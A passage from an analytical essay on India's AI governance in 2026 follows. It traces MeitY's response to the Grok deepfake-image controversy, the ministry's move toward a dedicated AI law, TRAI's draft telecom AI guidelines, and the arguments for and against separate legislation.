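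Even this shift in emphasis may partly reflect the occasions on which he spoke, since a long interview about a paper on data flows will naturally dwell on data, and a short speech at the launch of an index will promote the index. His own words also don't support the idea that he turned from promoting AI to managing deepfakes and generative models. The Dialogue held a consultation on the government's draft rules for AI-generated content, but the consultation alone doesn't establish a position on those rules.

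### 2026: from guidelines towards a law

The year began with a dispute over Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X. Users had used it to produce sexualised images of women from ordinary photographs. In early January MeitY gave X 72 hours to report what it had done about this and warned that the company could lose its safe harbour. The ministry acted under the existing IT Act and rules, and did so again in February, when it tightened takedown and labelling duties. The February amendments exempt routine editing, accessibility improvements and good-faith educational work, according to The Pioneer's *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary* (2026). The government later proposed that labels on synthetic video stay visible throughout.

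By the summer the ministry was saying that these tools might not be enough. IT Minister Ashwini Vaishnaw said in June that the IT law predated the rise of AI and that India might need a new legal framework. Krishnan, who had defended the absence of prescriptive rules eight months earlier, went further on 3 July. He said that "probably the time has come to look at a separate legislation" but gave no timetable.

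The newspaper Mint's *Pragmatism marks our move to keep AI in line* (2025) had suggested in November that the guidelines' results would show whether India needed a dedicated AI bill. Eight months is a short time to collect such results, and Krishnan cited none. He said existing law had so far coped with the first concerns about deepfakes and synthetic content. The ministry seems to have changed its mind more because of what it expected AI to do next than because of a measured failure of the voluntary system.

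On 8 October Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper within a month as the basis of a "techno-legal" framework, according to Hindustan Times' *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within a month* (2026). On 23 October he told a summit in New Delhi that AI's risks now warranted a law and that consultation would start in the coming weeks, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026).

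The telecom regulator was the first to act, publishing draft guidelines on the responsible use of AI in telecommunication systems on 30 October. Rai (2026) discusses them in *TRAI & AI*. This is an example of the sectoral approach, and the regulator did not have to wait for Parliament. But because the document is a draft and is called guidelines, it does not yet resolve the complaint that Indian AI policy lacks binding duties.

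The ministry's own consultation paper was still delayed on 6 December. MeitY cited developments in advanced AI models as the reason, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026). The newspaper linked the delay to worldwide concern about AI and encryption. The reason is more worrying than the month's delay, which is ordinary for a government paper. There will be new models next year too, and a ministry that waits for the technology to settle may never consult.

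The planned law has no published text, so nobody outside government can say which companies it would cover or what penalties it would carry. No response from Rizvi is known. His 2018 plan ended with legal changes but did not say whether they should include a general AI Act, so it does not show where he would stand.

### The arguments over a dedicated law

Vaishnaw's point about the age of the IT Act is a better argument for legislation than his emphasis on deepfakes, because the government has already written detailed deepfake rules under that Act. Those rules mainly cover platforms that carry other people's content, and a company that sells interviewing agents to employers is not obviously one of them. If the Act itself does not cover such companies, MeitY cannot bring them in by amending the rules. Parliament would have to do that, though it could amend the Act instead of passing a separate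 AI law.

Pattanaik (2026), in *From Guidelines to Law*, argues that the content of an Indian AI law matters more than whether Parliament passes one. He wants the law to borrow the EU's risk-based design, learn from Europe's mistakes, build on India's public digital systems, and hold government to the same standard as business. That last goal is hard to achieve without a statute, because voluntary codes put little pressure on the state.

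Some supporters of a law want it to cover much more. The Week (2026) reported in June on a New Delhi summit where the lawyer Pavan Duggal called for a comprehensive Act to replace fragmented rules. His firm helped organise the event, so its speakers' agreement is weak evidence of wider support. *The door is open* (2026), an opinion article in the Hindustan Times, expresses hope that India can set an example of inclusive AI governance for other emerging economies. That would be a welcome result of a good law, but it is little reason to pass one quickly.

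At the February summit, a panellist whom Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion Inclusion Innovation & the Future of AI* (2026) calls only Dean argued against starting with a general law. He said governments should presume that existing law on liability and products is sufficient until someone shows otherwise. He made an exception for "tail events", which are unlikely but would do great damage, and he has supported transparency legislation. The exception makes sense because courts usually compensate people after an injury, and compensation is little use after a catastrophe. The presumption is harder to defend for hiring or credit, where rejected applicants may never learn that a model was involved and so cannot bring the case that would show the law's weakness.

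Some analysts doubt that India shares the priorities of countries with leading AI laboratories. They told CNA (*Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing*, 2026) that India is not yet developing the most advanced AI, so wider adoption and its consequences are the more immediate concern. This is a good reason not to copy rules written for developers of the most powerful models, but a weaker reason to have no law, because wider adoption means AI systems will turn down more Indians for jobs and loans.

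A dedicated law might also be fairly light. When Vaishnaw announced the consultation paper, he said that legislation alone could not govern AI and that industry would have to take primary responsibility for its risks, according to IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026). He named safety as the most important subject, along with deepfakes and skills. Such an Act could add a few binding safety duties and leave most of the 2025 guidelines as they are.
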